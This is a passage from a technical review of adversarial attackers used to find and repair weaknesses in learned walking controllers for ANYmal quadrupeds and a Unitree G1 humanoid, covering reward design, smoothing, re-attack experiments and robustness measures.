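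*RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a boxing system that has reached real robots. The team trained G1 humanoids in simulation using two networks. One learns to beat the opponent, and the other learns to imitate the first network's whole history, which keeps old tactics in use after the first has moved on. In simulated matches against controllers trained by other methods, the system won 84% of bouts against one trained with a single fixed opponent, 76% against one that had always faced the latest opponent, and 69% against one that had faced a random selection of past opponents. Controllers trained against more varied opponents were harder to beat, which agrees with Vinitsky and colleagues' finding that variety in training helps. However, all of these opponents were transferred from other training runs. Yin and colleagues argue that their method approaches a Nash equilibrium,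 provided that each network learns a nearly optimal response to its opponent. Training a fresh attacker against the controller would directly test how close it came.

In these robot evaluations, the researchers never froze the finished controller and trained a new opponent against it. *Learning to Contest* (2026), which concerns software agents sharing a scarce resource, evaluates league training in roughly this way. It reports exploitability scores based on an opponent's best response, where a lower score means that the opponent can gain less. The scores ranged from 1.20 to 1.51 after training with a growing league of learned opponents, and from 1.90 to 2.24 after training with one unchanging opponent.

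## A simple quadruped controller: two rounds of attack and retraining

Shi and colleagues trained new attackers against retrained walking controllers, in work they presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2024. They attacked two controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal: one that had already worked in the field, and a minimal one simple enough to show the method step by step. After one round of retraining, new attackers toppled the robot again under the minimal controller in two separate experiments, both times mainly by pushing it from a side that the retraining had not covered.

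### The attacker's reward

Random pushes almost never topple a walking robot. An untrained attacker that earned a reward only for a fall would therefore rarely earn one, and would have little to learn from. Shi and colleagues instead score the attacker $\nu$ at every control step. Its objective is

$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+r_t^{\text{aux}}\big)\Big]-\lambda\prod_i\|W_i\|_\infty$$

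The last term keeps the attack smooth, and $W_i$ stands for the weights of the attacker's $i$-th layer. $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ equals 1 until the robot fails by falling or hitting something with its body. The attacker loses a point for every step the robot survives, so it scores higher the earlier the robot falls. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Rudin and colleagues used for walking, the attacker would lose 100 points if the robot never fell and about 40 if it fell after a second.

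The auxiliary reward $r_t^{\text{aux}}$ gives partial credit for making the robot unsteady:

$$r_t^{\text{aux}}=c_{\text{orient}}\,g_z+c_{\text{shake}}(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2)+c_{\text{torque}}\sum_j \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}}-1\Big)$$

The quantity $g_z$ measures tilt, rising from −1 when the robot is upright towards 1 as it tips over. The body rolls at speed $\omega_x$ and pitches at speed $\omega_y$, so the squares of these speeds measure shaking. The sum adds up how far the torque $\tau_j$ at each joint exceeds a limit, as a fraction of that limit. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a joint within its limit adds nothing.

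For attacks that aim at a fall, Shi and colleagues set the weights to 0.1 for tilt, 0.05 for shaking and 5 for torque. The attacker then earns 0.2 points per step when the body rolls at 2 radians per second, and 0.5 when a single joint is 10% over its limit. These amounts are substantial next to the one-point penalty, which a joint 20% over its limit would cancel.

To see which parts of the reward mattered, they trained attackers with some of them removed, and one attacker with a zero-sum reward:

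| Attacker's reward | Training updates until it settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Zero-sum | 320 | No |
| No penalty for surviving steps | 280 | No |
| No credit for tilt or shaking | 650 | Yes |
| No credit for torque | 720 | Yes |

Without some of the partial credit, the attacker took around three times as long to train but still found an attack. The penalty for each step the robot survives was essential. Without it, an attacker can keep earning points while the robot sways and strains, and a fall would stop it from earning more.

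### Why the zero-sum attacker failed

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, an attacker trained with a zero-sum reward made the robot follow its commands badly and use larger torques, but never made it fall. Pinto's and Vinitsky's groups also used zero-sum rewards, which are the obvious choice for an attacker.

The cause is the controller's own reward, which the attacker receives with its sign reversed. In Rudin and colleagues' reward, the controller earns $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$ for following the commanded velocity, where $e$ is the error in metres per second. At a command of 0.4 m/s, a robot that stands still earns 0.53 of a possible 1, and one that walks backwards at 0.4 m/s earns 0.08. The attacker can push this term close to zero but never below, whereas the penalty terms have no lower limit. One penalty is four times the square of the body's vertical speed, so a body that bounces at 0.5 m/s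 loses 1 point, as much as perfect tracking earns.

Once the penalties outweigh the earnings, the controller loses points at every step and the zero-sum attacker gains them. A fall ends the run, and the reward from then on is zero. Suppose one attacker holds the controller's reward at −1 per second for a whole 20-second run, while another topples the robot after two seconds at the same rate. Ignoring the discount, the zero-sum reward gives the first attacker 20 points and the second 2. Under the penalty of one point per step, at 50 steps a second, the first attacker loses 1,000 points and the second loses only 100.

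This argument holds only if the penalties are large. If the controller's total reward stayed positive even when it walked badly, a fall would be its worst outcome, and a zero-sum attacker would have a reason to cause one. But Shi and colleagues point out that rewards for real robots tend to contain many terms, such as those for foot clearance and torque.

Zero-sum attackers are still used on quadrupeds. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) both describe attackers for ANYmal whose reward is the negative of the controller's, which saves designing a separate one. One of the first paper's scores is the controller's average reward per step, which a zero-sum attacker is well suited to lowering. For a humanoid, *Keep on Going* (2025) instead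 describes an attacker whose reward depends only on the robot's stability.

### Smoothing the attack

Ordinary reinforcement learning with the attacker's reward tends to produce pushes that jump between full force in one direction and full force in the other, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) explain it with optimal control theory in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* Suppose an action $a$ can take any value from −1 to 1, its effect is proportional to its size, and effort is not penalized. The benefit of the action at any moment is then $ka$ for some number $k$, so the best action is 1 when $k$ is positive and −1 when $k$ is negative. When Seyde and colleagues restricted learned controllers to the two extremes, most did about as well as ordinary ones on standard simulated tasks.

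An attacker isn't penalized for the force it uses, so the same reasoning applies. But real disturbances rarely keep flipping between positive and negative. For example, the errors that Shi and colleagues recorded in ANYmal's estimate of its orientation did not follow this pattern.

Charging the attacker for effort would encourage moderate pushes, since the best choice for a benefit of $ka-a^2$ is $a=k/2$, as long as that lies within the limits. However, Seyde and colleagues found that such charges can stop a learner from exploring enough. Shi and colleagues chose to limit how sharply the attacker's output can change when its input changes. The usual measure of this is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $c$ for which

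$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le c\,\|x-y\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$. It is hard to calculate exactly for a neural network, but easy to bound. Each unit in a layer adds up its inputs after multiplying them by weights. If no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, the sum can't change by more than $\epsilon$ times the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. The largest such total in a layer is the norm $\|W_i\|_\infty$. Common activation functions such as ReLU never enlarge a change, so the product of the norms over all layers is an upper bound on $c$. In a network with two layers whose norms are 5 and 4, for example, shifting every input by up to 0.01 can move an output by at most 0.2.

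The last term of the attacker's objective is this product, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets how much smoothness counts. The idea comes partly from *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (Liu, Williams and colleagues, 2022), where it was used to make networks blend smoothly between three-dimensional shapes. Liu and colleagues describe the product as a loose bound, because it ignores what the activation functions do, but found it effective in practice. They also showed that when sharp changes are penalized only at sampled inputs, a network can satisfy the penalty by making its sharp changes between the samples. A penalty on the weights avoids this problem because it applies to every input.

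The smoother attackers still toppled the robot in simulation. The choice of $\lambda$ matters because a very large value would reduce the attacker's output to a constant push. Smoothing also limits which attacks the search can find, so a controller that withstands smooth attacks might still fail against jerky ones.

### Standard pushes against a learned attacker

The minimal controller comes from Rudin and colleagues' published code, with the ground measurements removed from its input. It has no memory of earlier steps. Its network has two hidden layers and receives 48 numbers, which describe the commanded velocity, the robot's posture and movement, and the controller's previous output. The original training recipe includes random shoves, but Shi and colleagues say they trained their controller without random disturbances.

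In the simulator, the robot walks forward over flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The attacker is a network of similar design that receives the same 48 numbers. It outputs a horizontal push on the body 50 times a second, up to 100 N along the robot's length and 100 N sideways. Each limit is about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kg robot.

Shi and colleagues compared this attacker with four tests of the kind that researchers normally use:

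- a constant push of random size and direction
- a random push that changes every two seconds
- a push at maximum force that takes a new random direction every two seconds
- a single random shove that lasts 0.2 seconds

All four tests used the same force limits as the attacker, which at this stage could push the robot to only one side. None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker toppled the robot every time.

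Because the limits on force are equal, the difference must come from the timing and order of the pushes. Random pushes don't depend on the robot's movements, but an attacker that receives the robot's state can wait until the body is swaying and then push it further the same way. The attacker can also change its push 100 times in two seconds, while some of the standard pushes stay constant for that long. The comparison doesn't separate these two advantages, because none of the standard tests changed that quickly or responded to the robot.

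Tests with random pushes remain common. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tenth-of-a-second shoves of 50 to 300 N on controllers trained with up to 150 N. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) reports 2,000 random shoves that changed the robot's speed by up to 3 m/s, three times as much as in training. All the controllers in that comparison did well within their training range. These tests measure how hard a shove a robot can usually take, and Shi and colleagues accept that they are useful for large disturbances. But a thousand trials without a fall are little evidence that a robot can withstand a sequence of weaker pushes that random sampling is unlikely to produce.

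Learned attackers can also defeat controllers that are not neural networks. Shi and colleagues tested theirs against a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans the robot's next movements using a physical model of the robot. The attacker toppled a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped by altering the commands and the sensed orientation.

### A hundred volunteers

Developers often look for a controller's weaknesses by pushing the robot. To see how well people do at this, Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the minimal controller in simulation. The volunteers used joysticks to push the body with up to 100 N on each axis. They could also override the commands for sideways speed (up to 0.5 m/s) and turning (up to 0.5 radians per second). After learning to use the system, each volunteer had five minutes to attack the controller.

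Only three of the volunteers made the robot fall. When they succeeded, they took an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. A learned attacker took 1.38 seconds on average. The robot's body was rolling at 5.04 radians per second as it fell, compared with 2.80 for the volunteer who caused the most violent falls.

Shi and colleagues limited this attacker to make its contest with the volunteers fairer. It received no joint readings, because the volunteers could see only the simulator's display. It could change its output only five times a second, because people can't move a joystick much faster. Its success suggests that the earlier attacker did not need 50 changes a second to beat the standard tests, although this one could also alter the steering commands.

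The learned attackers had far more practice than the volunteers. In the reward experiments, an attacker needed 240 training updates, which would be about 130 hours of simulated walking at the batch size that Rudin and colleagues used for walking. Each volunteer had five minutes. The challenge is good evidence that a short manual test will probably miss this controller's weaknesses, but much weaker evidence about what a skilled tester could find in a month.

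### Pushes from one side, then from both

The attacker from the standard-test comparison was also used in the first stage of a cycle of attack, retraining and re-attack. All three stages took place in simulation, with the robot walking at 0.4 m/s on flat ground.

1. Shi and colleagues trained an attacker that could push forwards, backwards and to one side, but not to the other side. It made the robot fall.
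2. They finetuned the controller on this attacker's pushes.
3. They trained a fresh attacker against the finetuned controller and allowed it to push to both sides. It also made the robot fall, mostly with pushes to the side that had been off limits before.

The fresh attacker made the controller fall, but it had a larger attack space than the first attacker. The controller had never been trained against pushes to the newly allowed side, so the fall shows a gap in what the retraining covered. It doesn't show whether the retraining worked on the side it covered.

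The attacker's choice of the new side weakly suggests that the old side had become harder to exploit. A quadruped's left and right sides are nearly the same, so an attacker might have picked the new side about half the time even if the finetuning had achieved nothing. Several fresh attackers that all chose the new side would have been stronger evidence.

The experiment shows that resistance to a push from one side doesn't necessarily carry over to a push from the other. Nothing in an ordinary network links the two responses, so each has to appear in training, even though the required movements are the same with left and right exchanged. In Vinitsky and colleagues' example of the robot in the wind, training against one side even made the other side more dangerous. The same might have happened to ANYmal. Attacking the original controller from the new side would have shown whether the weakness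 was there before the finetuning.

### Two rounds against a known gap

In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately left a gap in the controller's training. They used the minimal controller again, but this time trained it with random pushes that came only from within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind, so the robot never practised against pushes from the side. Their push tests confirmed that it was weak there.

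The first attacker toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After finetuning on this attack, the controller withstood leftward pushes better but was still weak against rightward ones. A second attacker, trained against the finetuned controller, exploited this weakness by toppling the robot to the right. Shi and colleagues then finetuned the controller on the second attacker too, which made it more resistant to pushes in both directions.

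This is stronger evidence about retraining than the three-stage experiment. Shi and colleagues mention no restriction on the direction of either attacker, so the second seems to have had no more freedom than the first. If so, the controller failed a proper re-attack after one round of retraining. The first attacker could have pushed either way, but it settled on the left, and the finetuning fixed only the weakness it had exploited.

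Shi and colleagues report that each training run converges on a particular strategy, even when the controller has several weaknesses, so a single attacker usually exposes only one of them. They suggest starting attackers from different random weights, though this gives no control over which attacks turn up. Changing the reward gives more control. With all three auxiliary reward weights at zero, they got an attack that made the robot's body hit one of its own front legs. With only the torque term, at a weight of 20, they got one that overloaded a knee motor. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) applies the same idea to the ground instead of to pushes, using a search algorithm that looks for terrains that make a robot fail in as many different ways as possible.

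Shi and colleagues tested the twice-finetuned controller only with constant pushes, not with a third attacker. They found the smallest steady force in each direction that made it fall. They measured the original and once-finetuned controllers the same way, so the results show clearly how the two gaps changed with each round. The rightward weakness was already present in the original controller, so finetuning against leftward pushes didn't create it.

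However, constant pushes are a much easier test than a learned attacker. In standard tests, constant pushes of up to 100 N never toppled the minimal controller, but a learned attacker within the same limits always did. Raising the force until the robot falls is more informative, but still can't reveal a weakness to pushes that change direction at the wrong moment. Retraining closed much of the gap in robustness that the designers had created, but it is unknown whether a new attacker could still topple the final controller.

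*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports similar measurements for a two-legged robot. Training with an attacker raised the robot's average time to a fall under constant pushes from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds and made its resistance more even across directions. As with ANYmal, the even resistance is good evidence against a large weakness on one side, but little evidence of how the robot would handle pushes that respond to its movements.

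### The smallest force that topples the robot

Reporting only whether a robot fell hides a lot. A controller that falls to a 20 N push and one that falls only at 95 N both fail against an attacker with a limit of 100 N. Shi and colleagues therefore proposed using attackers to measure robustness on a scale. Let $\nu_F$ be an attacker that may use no more than a force $F$ on each axis. The measure for a controller $\pi$ is

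$$F_{\min}(\pi)=\min\{F:\ \nu_F\text{ makes }\pi\text{ fall}\}$$

and a higher value means a more robust controller.

Shi and colleagues trained a single attacker to work at different force limits by giving it the current limit as an extra input and varying that limit at random during training. Training a separate attacker for every limit would take too long, and scaling down the output of a 100 N attacker wouldn't be a fair substitute, because tactics that work at 100 N may be useless at 50 N. With the limit as an input, the attacker can learn different tactics for different limits. It also received measurements of the ground, which let it adapt its attack to the terrain.

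The measurement works as follows.

1. Freeze the controller and train an attacker of this kind against it.
2. Run the attacker with a limit at which it makes the robot fall.
3. Lower the limit gradually until the robot stays up.
4. Record the smallest limit at which it fell, and repeat on other terrains.

Lowering the force limit step by step makes sense because the best possible attacker never does worse with a higher limit. If it can succeed with 60 N, it can also succeed with a limit of 80 N by leaving the extra force unused. A learned attacker may be less consistent, but it should roughly follow the same pattern.

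Shi and colleagues compared three controllers, all similar to the minimal one but with measurements of the ground as an extra input. The first was trained without domain randomization. The second was trained with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. The third was a copy of the second, finetuned against an attacker, and they trained a new attacker to test it. The controller trained without randomization fell under the least force. The randomized controller withstood more, and the finetuned one withstood the most, with a marked improvement on difficult, uneven ground.

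The randomized controller had trained with random forces of up to 100 N, but an attacker with the same limit still toppled it. This supports the hypothesis of Shi and colleagues that training with random disturbances leaves weaknesses. Random pushes did make the controller more robust, and they see random disturbances and learned attacks as complementary training methods.

A fresh attacker, using the same kind of force as before, could still topple the robot after its controller was finetuned, but needed more force to do it. The re-attacks in the other two experiments showed only that the robot fell, while this one also shows how much the retraining helped. That is more useful because a designer can compare the toppling force with the shoves a robot is likely to meet at work.

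Each recorded toppling force is only an upper limit on the force the controller can withstand in the worst case. If a controller falls at 60 N, a better attacker might need only 40 N. A high value can therefore mean that the controller is strong or that the attacker trained badly. Shi and colleagues trained a different attacker for each controller, so part of the gap between two controllers in any ranking based on this measure could come from their attackers. Training several attackers per controller and keeping the lowest toppling force would reduce this risk.

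The finetuned controller also had more training than the randomized one it came from. None of the three controllers got an equal amount of extra training with only random pushes, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the attacker rather than from the extra training.

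## A field-tested quadruped controller: retraining that withstood re-attack

The second controller that Shi and colleagues attacked was much harder to topple than the minimal one. ANYmal robots had used it to win an underground robotics competition in 2021. A learned attacker still defeated it, both in simulation and on a real robot. After one round of finetuning, new attackers could no longer make it fall, even with larger sensor errors than before. Retraining worked better here than in any of the re-attacks on the minimal controller, but this result is based on very few reported runs.

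### A controller with no recorded falls

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues reported that their controller never fell in any field deployment. They tested it in snow, in caves and on a 2.2 km hiking loop in the Alps, which the robot finished in 78 minutes, about the time a hiking guide gives for people. The controller was also used in the Subterranean Challenge run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. According to *ArtPlanner* (2023), eight teams sent robots into an unfamiliar underground course to find objects and determine their positions. Four ANYmal robots with this controller covered more than 1,700 m there without a fall, and their team won.

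The controller learned in two stages. First, a "teacher" network learned through PPO, with perfect information about the ground, its friction and any force on the robot. A "student" network then learned to imitate it using only what a real robot can sense. The student has a memory that lets it infer from recent steps whether the floor is slippery or its map of the ground is wrong.

Miki and colleagues randomized the robot's mass, pushed and twisted its body, and sometimes made its feet slip. They also distorted the student's terrain heights, severely in 40% of the training runs. But their formula for the student's input adds noise only to those heights, not to the robot's reading of its own tilt, so the controller seems to have had little or no practice with wrong tilt readings.

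### Small disturbances within realistic limits

Shi and colleagues let their attacker change three things:

- the commanded velocity, up to 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways and 0.5 radians per second in turning
- the sensed orientation, by up to 3 degrees
- the forces on the feet, up to 15 N

Each value can change by only a tenth of its maximum per control step, so the error in sensed tilt grows by at most 0.3 degrees per step, and a command takes 0.4 seconds to swing from full forward to full reverse. The force limit is under 3% of the weight of the competition robot, which *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) gives as 55 kg with its payload. The attacker received the same 341 numbers as the controller, including the phase of each leg's step, so it could time a disturbance for when a foot was in the air.

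The 3-degree limit has the most direct support. Shi and colleagues compared ANYmal's own orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements as the robot crossed a flat indoor floor, and the error peaked at almost 3 degrees. They expect larger errors when its feet slide on slippery or uneven ground.

Measurements on other robots suggest that an error of 3 degrees is towards the high end. In *Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion for Legged Robots* (2025), at the most extreme moment of a fast turn on the spot, the true roll was 2.49 degrees and the standard estimate was 1.74, an error of 0.75 degrees. *GAIT* (2026) reports a mean rotation error of about 1.2 degrees for a standard filter on slippery ground, although peak errors would be higher. The error also depends heavily on the estimator. On two outdoor surfaces in *DogLegs* (2025), the largest tilt errors of a conventional method were about three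 times those of a newer one with extra sensors on the legs. A limit that is fair for one robot may therefore be too harsh for another with better sensing.

An attack can stay within realistic limits and still be unrealistic. A real estimator may sometimes be wrong by 3 degrees, but its errors aren't chosen to suit the robot's current sway or timed to match an awkward command from the operator. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such a failure in operation "non-negligible", but the controller's field record suggests the risk is small. Nobody has estimated how often a natural sequence of errors would come close to a learned one.

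### No single kind of attack was enough

Shi and colleagues trained a separate attacker for every combination of the three kinds of disturbance: changing the commands, changing the sensed orientation, and pushing the feet. No attacker limited to one kind toppled the robot, but every attacker that could use two or all three did.

A combined attacker can in principle always match a single one by leaving its extra outputs at zero, but it has more to learn and might have trained worse. That it succeeded each time suggests that the combinations were much more dangerous. Shi and colleagues don't analyse the mechanism, but one possibility is that a sudden sideways command makes the robot shift its weight, and a false tilt reading at that moment makes it correct in the wrong direction. Either alone would leave it enough margin to recover.

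This controller would have passed separate tests of commands, sensor errors and forces. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites the finding as a reason to worry about weak attacks timed to a robot's gait.

The single attacks failed only within these limits, since a large enough force on the feet would make any quadruped fall. The results also report only success or failure for each combination, without the number of training runs, so one of the single attackers may have failed because it trained badly.

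### Attacks on the real robot

For the hardware test, Shi and colleagues limited the attacker to two of its three kinds of disturbance, commands and orientation errors. Both are inputs to the controller, so software can alter them exactly. They left out the third, a force on each foot, because nobody can apply one precisely and change it rapidly while the robot walks.

They ran the same test in simulation and on a real ANYmal on flat ground. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance in both. To protect the hardware, they stopped the real robot before it hit the floor, so its "falls" are losses of balance that they judged would have ended in a fall. The joint movements in simulation and reality were similar. This matters for the rest of the experiment because an attacker trained in simulation might simply exploit errors in the simulator.

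When Shi and colleagues scaled the orientation errors down from 3 degrees to 2, the attack failed in simulation and on the robot. They shrank an existing attack, though, and a new attacker trained with a 2-degree limit might have learned better tactics for small errors, so the test doesn't establish that the original controller was safe up to 2 degrees. It does show that the 3-degree errors were only a little larger than the existing attack needed, and that the controller had only a modest weakness to repair.

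### Stairs, collisions and overloaded knees

Shi and colleagues kept the hardware tests on flat ground for safety, but they also ran the attacker on stairs in simulation. The attacker received the terrain heights, so it could take the stairs into account. It first used the commands to turn the robot and bring it to the edge of the stairs, then made it fall there. On flat ground, it attacked immediately.

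The attacker's reward has no term for stairs and favours an early fall, so moving the robot to a dangerous place must have increased the reward despite the delay. Miki and colleagues had already described a related weakness. The robot may step off a narrow cliff because it can't see the ground beyond the edge and the controller assumes that the surface continues. Commands that would be harmless in a corridor could be dangerous there, and speed limits alone don't rule them out.

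A robot can be damaged without falling. Shi and colleagues used other reward weights to train attackers that made the body strike a front leg or overloaded a knee motor. These attackers needed only commands and orientation errors, not pushes. The knee exceeded its limit when the robot landed on a single foot. A controller could become very good at staying upright and still be vulnerable to either attack.

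Changing the reward by hand finds only the kinds of failure that a designer has thought of. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) automates part of the search by choosing tests that differ from the failures already found. In just 30 tests of a quadruped, 10 of them random, the method found two symmetric groups of sideways and turning commands that the robot followed badly. Each command stayed fixed during a run, and most failures were large errors in speed, so this search is simpler than finding a sequence that topples the robot. But the method could have helped with the minimal controller, where each attacker found a weakness on one side and missed its mirror image.

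### One attack in twenty

To harden the controller, Shi and colleagues trained an attacker that could use all three kinds of disturbance, then finetuned the controller against it. In each run, the controller had a 5% chance of facing this attacker instead of the random disturbances. Gleave and colleagues had used attacks in half or all of their runner's practice games, and Tseng and colleagues had used them in 18% of KataGo's.

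The reward stayed the same, so the controller was in effect maximising a weighted average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ 0.95\,\mathbb{E}[\text{return under random disturbances}]+0.05\,\mathbb{E}[\text{return under attack}]$$

The weights explain why a larger share is risky. Suppose that a slow, wide-legged gait costs $x$ points of return in an ordinary run and gains $y$ points in a run under attack. With a share $p$ of attacks, training favours the cautious gait whenever

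$$p\,y>(1-p)\,x.$$

At $p=0.05$, shuffling raises average reward only if the reward it gains under attack, $y$, is more than 19 times the reward it loses without attacks. At $p=0.5$, the gain only has to exceed the loss. A fall ends the run and forfeits all later reward, so $y$ can be large, and a controller attacked half the time may well end up shuffling everywhere. Shi and colleagues warn of this over-cautious behaviour but report results only for the 5% mixture, so another share might have worked better.

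Memory may also have made it easier for this controller than for most to combine the two kinds of run. It could learn to detect when its sensed tilt no longer fits the recent movement of its joints, and act cautiously only then. A controller without memory, such as the minimal one, has to respond the same way in both cases.

Shi and colleagues checked for over-caution by comparing the two versions in ordinary walking. The changes after finetuning were:

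| Terrain | Average error in following commands (m/s) | Average joint torque (Nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | +0.002 | +0.42 |
| Regular stairs | +0.008 | +0.26 |
| Scattered stones | +0.006 | −0.26 |
| Rough ground | −0.006 | −1.76 |

The largest increase in error, 0.008 m/s, is less than 1% of the 1.2 m/s top speed that Miki and colleagues measured for the controller on flat ground. Shi and colleagues found no significant change in how well the robot followed commands. They don't give the spread between runs, but even if these differences are real, they are too small to matter to an operator. On this evidence, retraining made the controller more robust with almost no loss of accuracy in following commands, whereas Gleave and colleagues' runner lost noticeably more games to normal opponents after its mixed practice.

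### The re-attack

Shi and colleagues then trained new attackers against the finetuned controller, but these failed to topple it. A second re-attack also failed, even though the team had raised the limit on orientation errors from 3 to 5 degrees, the most they thought a realistic scenario would justify. The real robot stayed up when the operator added pushes during the attack.

The original controller lost its balance under errors of up to 3 degrees. The finetuned one withstood the strongest attack the team could find with errors of up to 5 degrees, which is a harder test.

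Shi and colleagues also disturbed the robot on a wet, slippery whiteboard and on a soft mattress. It quickly lost its balance with the original controller but recovered with the finetuned one. They also walked the finetuned robot over slopes, sand, slippery ditches and steep mountain roads, but the indoor tests are more informative because they compare both controllers on the same surfaces. The attacker's options did not include a mattress, so the improvement seems to extend somewhat beyond the attacks used in training.

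### How strong is the evidence?

The main weakness of this evidence is that Shi and colleagues don't report how many times they tried to re-attack the controller. They mention "a failed trial of reattack learning" and, for the larger test, retrained attackers in the plural. The number matters because a single attacker can easily miss a weakness, as the experiment with biased pushes showed. If a training run had an even chance of finding an attack that works, one run would miss it half the time, while five independent runs would all miss it only 3% of the time. Without the count, a reader can't tell which of these situations applies.

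It is also unclear which disturbances the re-attack included. The attacker used for finetuning could change commands, orientation and foot forces. Shi and colleagues state the new limit for orientation, but don't say whether the new attackers could push the feet in simulation, as they could not on the real robot. If the re-attack used only commands and orientation, it left out the foot forces the controller had trained against and provides little evidence about combinations that involve them. The operator's pushes partly fill this gap on hardware, but the volunteers' attempts on the minimal controller showed that a person pushing by hand is a poor substitute for a learned attacker.

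*MAGICS* (2024) measured the force applied to a real robot. A person tugged a Unitree Go-2 quadruped from various angles for 25 seconds while it ran a safety controller trained against a learned attacker. The force peaked above 120 N, and the robot stayed up. This test doesn't replace a re-attack, but because the force was measured, another laboratory can repeat the test and compare results.

Shi and colleagues also do not describe a new search for attacker settings that suit the finetuned controller. If Andam and colleagues' findings apply here, a fair re-attack requires that search.

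The experiment also lacked a control for the extra training. The original training seems to have included no errors in sensed tilt, so the finetuned controller may have improved a good deal just from being trained on them for the first time. A second copy, finetuned with random orientation errors of up to 3 degrees and then attacked in the same way, would have shown how much the learned attacker contributed.

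The field-tested controller may have held when the minimal one fell again because retraining had less to fix. The original attack on it succeeded only with a combination of disturbances, and stopped working when its orientation errors were reduced by a third. The minimal controller faced pushes of up to 100 N after little or no practice with sideways forces, and its weaknesses were easy to exploit. The field-tested controller's memory and its long training with random disturbances probably helped too. Shi and colleagues changed all of these things at once, so their experiments can't show which mattered most.

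The researchers don't claim to have removed every weakness, and they list the lack of a theoretical guarantee that the method covers them all as a limitation. They also don't report a re-attack on stairs, where the first attacker had found a tactic that isn't possible on flat ground, or one that rewarded the attacker for collisions and overloaded motors.

### The inputs nobody attacked

The attackers never altered the terrain heights, which make up 208 of the controller's 341 inputs. Shi and colleagues expect these inputs to be vulnerable too, but left them out because reinforcement learning may be a poor way to train an attacker that has to output 208 numbers at every step. They suggested using generative models instead.

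Miki and colleagues had tested failures of vision, but not failures designed by an attacker. When they covered the sensors, so that the controller received random noise as its map, the robot still climbed two steps and came down, with one hard landing. When they put a transparent block in its path, it walked into the block, then corrected its estimate of the ground and stepped up. Random noise is relatively easy to recognise, but if the map is wrong and plausible, such as one that shows solid floor just past the edge of a stair, the controller has no warning until its foot is already over the drop.

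Later papers still identify vision as a weak point. *PROOF* (2026) describes degraded vision as a cause of catastrophic failure in walking robots, and *CAP* (2026) notes that few methods examine how controllers behave when the degradation persists. The attacker in *Keep on Going* does alter a humanoid's terrain map by scaling and shifting the heights. This avoids the problem of the map's size, since a few numbers can distort the whole map, but it can't create a false floor at one particular spot.

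### Later attacks and defences

No independent group appears to have repeated the re-attack on Miki and colleagues' controller. The result still depends on one team, three of whose members had helped build the controller. Experiments on other robots have had mixed results. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), successive defences for a humanoid fixed specific failures, but later attacks got around several of those defences.

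Other researchers have changed the training itself. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* trains a quadruped's controller together with a network that chooses pushes according to the robot's state, much like Shi and colleagues' attacker. It adds a constraint on the ratio between a measure of how badly the robot walks and the strength of the push, so a weaker push is allowed to cause less disruption. This addresses the failure Shi and colleagues found, in which small disturbances had a large effect. However, training can enforce the constraint only for the pushes the network produces.

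Another option is to leave the walking controller unchanged and add a filter that corrects its actions when a fall becomes likely. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests this on a simulated Unitree Go2, with adversarial forces of up to 50 N at any point on the torso. The robot stayed safe in 16% of runs without a filter and in 38% with an older filter that intervenes only at the last moment. With the new filter, which intervenes earlier and more gradually, it stayed safe in all 50 runs. The attacker was trained against the older filter's fallback controller, so an attacker trained against the new filter would be a harder test.

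## A humanoid robot trained in alternation with its attacker

Shi and colleagues retrained their field-tested quadruped controller against an attacker that had finished learning. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a humanoid's controller and its attacker in turns, so the attacker kept learning as the controller improved. Their attacker also learned when to interfere. On a real robot, the resulting controller crossed stairs, sand and gravel more reliably than one trained with random disturbances. But Zhang and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against it, so their evidence mostly concerns ordinary disturbances.

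The robot is the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. Zhang and colleagues posted the paper in July 2025 as *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. By the November 2025 revision they had retitled it *Keep on Going*, and they kept that title for the March 2026 conference version. The experiments differ slightly between the original and retitled versions, and the figures below come from the retitled one unless noted otherwise.

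The team trained controllers for two tasks. In the walking task, the robot follows velocity commands over uneven ground, and its inputs include 121 measurements of the ground's height. In the whole-body task, it imitates recorded movements, including dances.

### Small errors in many places

The attacker can't push the robot. It adds small errors to what the controller senses and to what the motors do:

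| What the attacker alters | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Sensed rotation speed of the body | 0.2 rad/s |
| Sensed direction of gravity | 0.05 on each axis, about 3 degrees of tilt |
| Sensed joint angles | 0.015 rad, just under 1 degree |
| Sensed joint speeds | 0.5 rad/s |
| Measured ground heights | 20%, plus or minus 2.5 cm |
| Controller's output | 0.02 |
| Settings of the PD rule, and joint torques | 5% |

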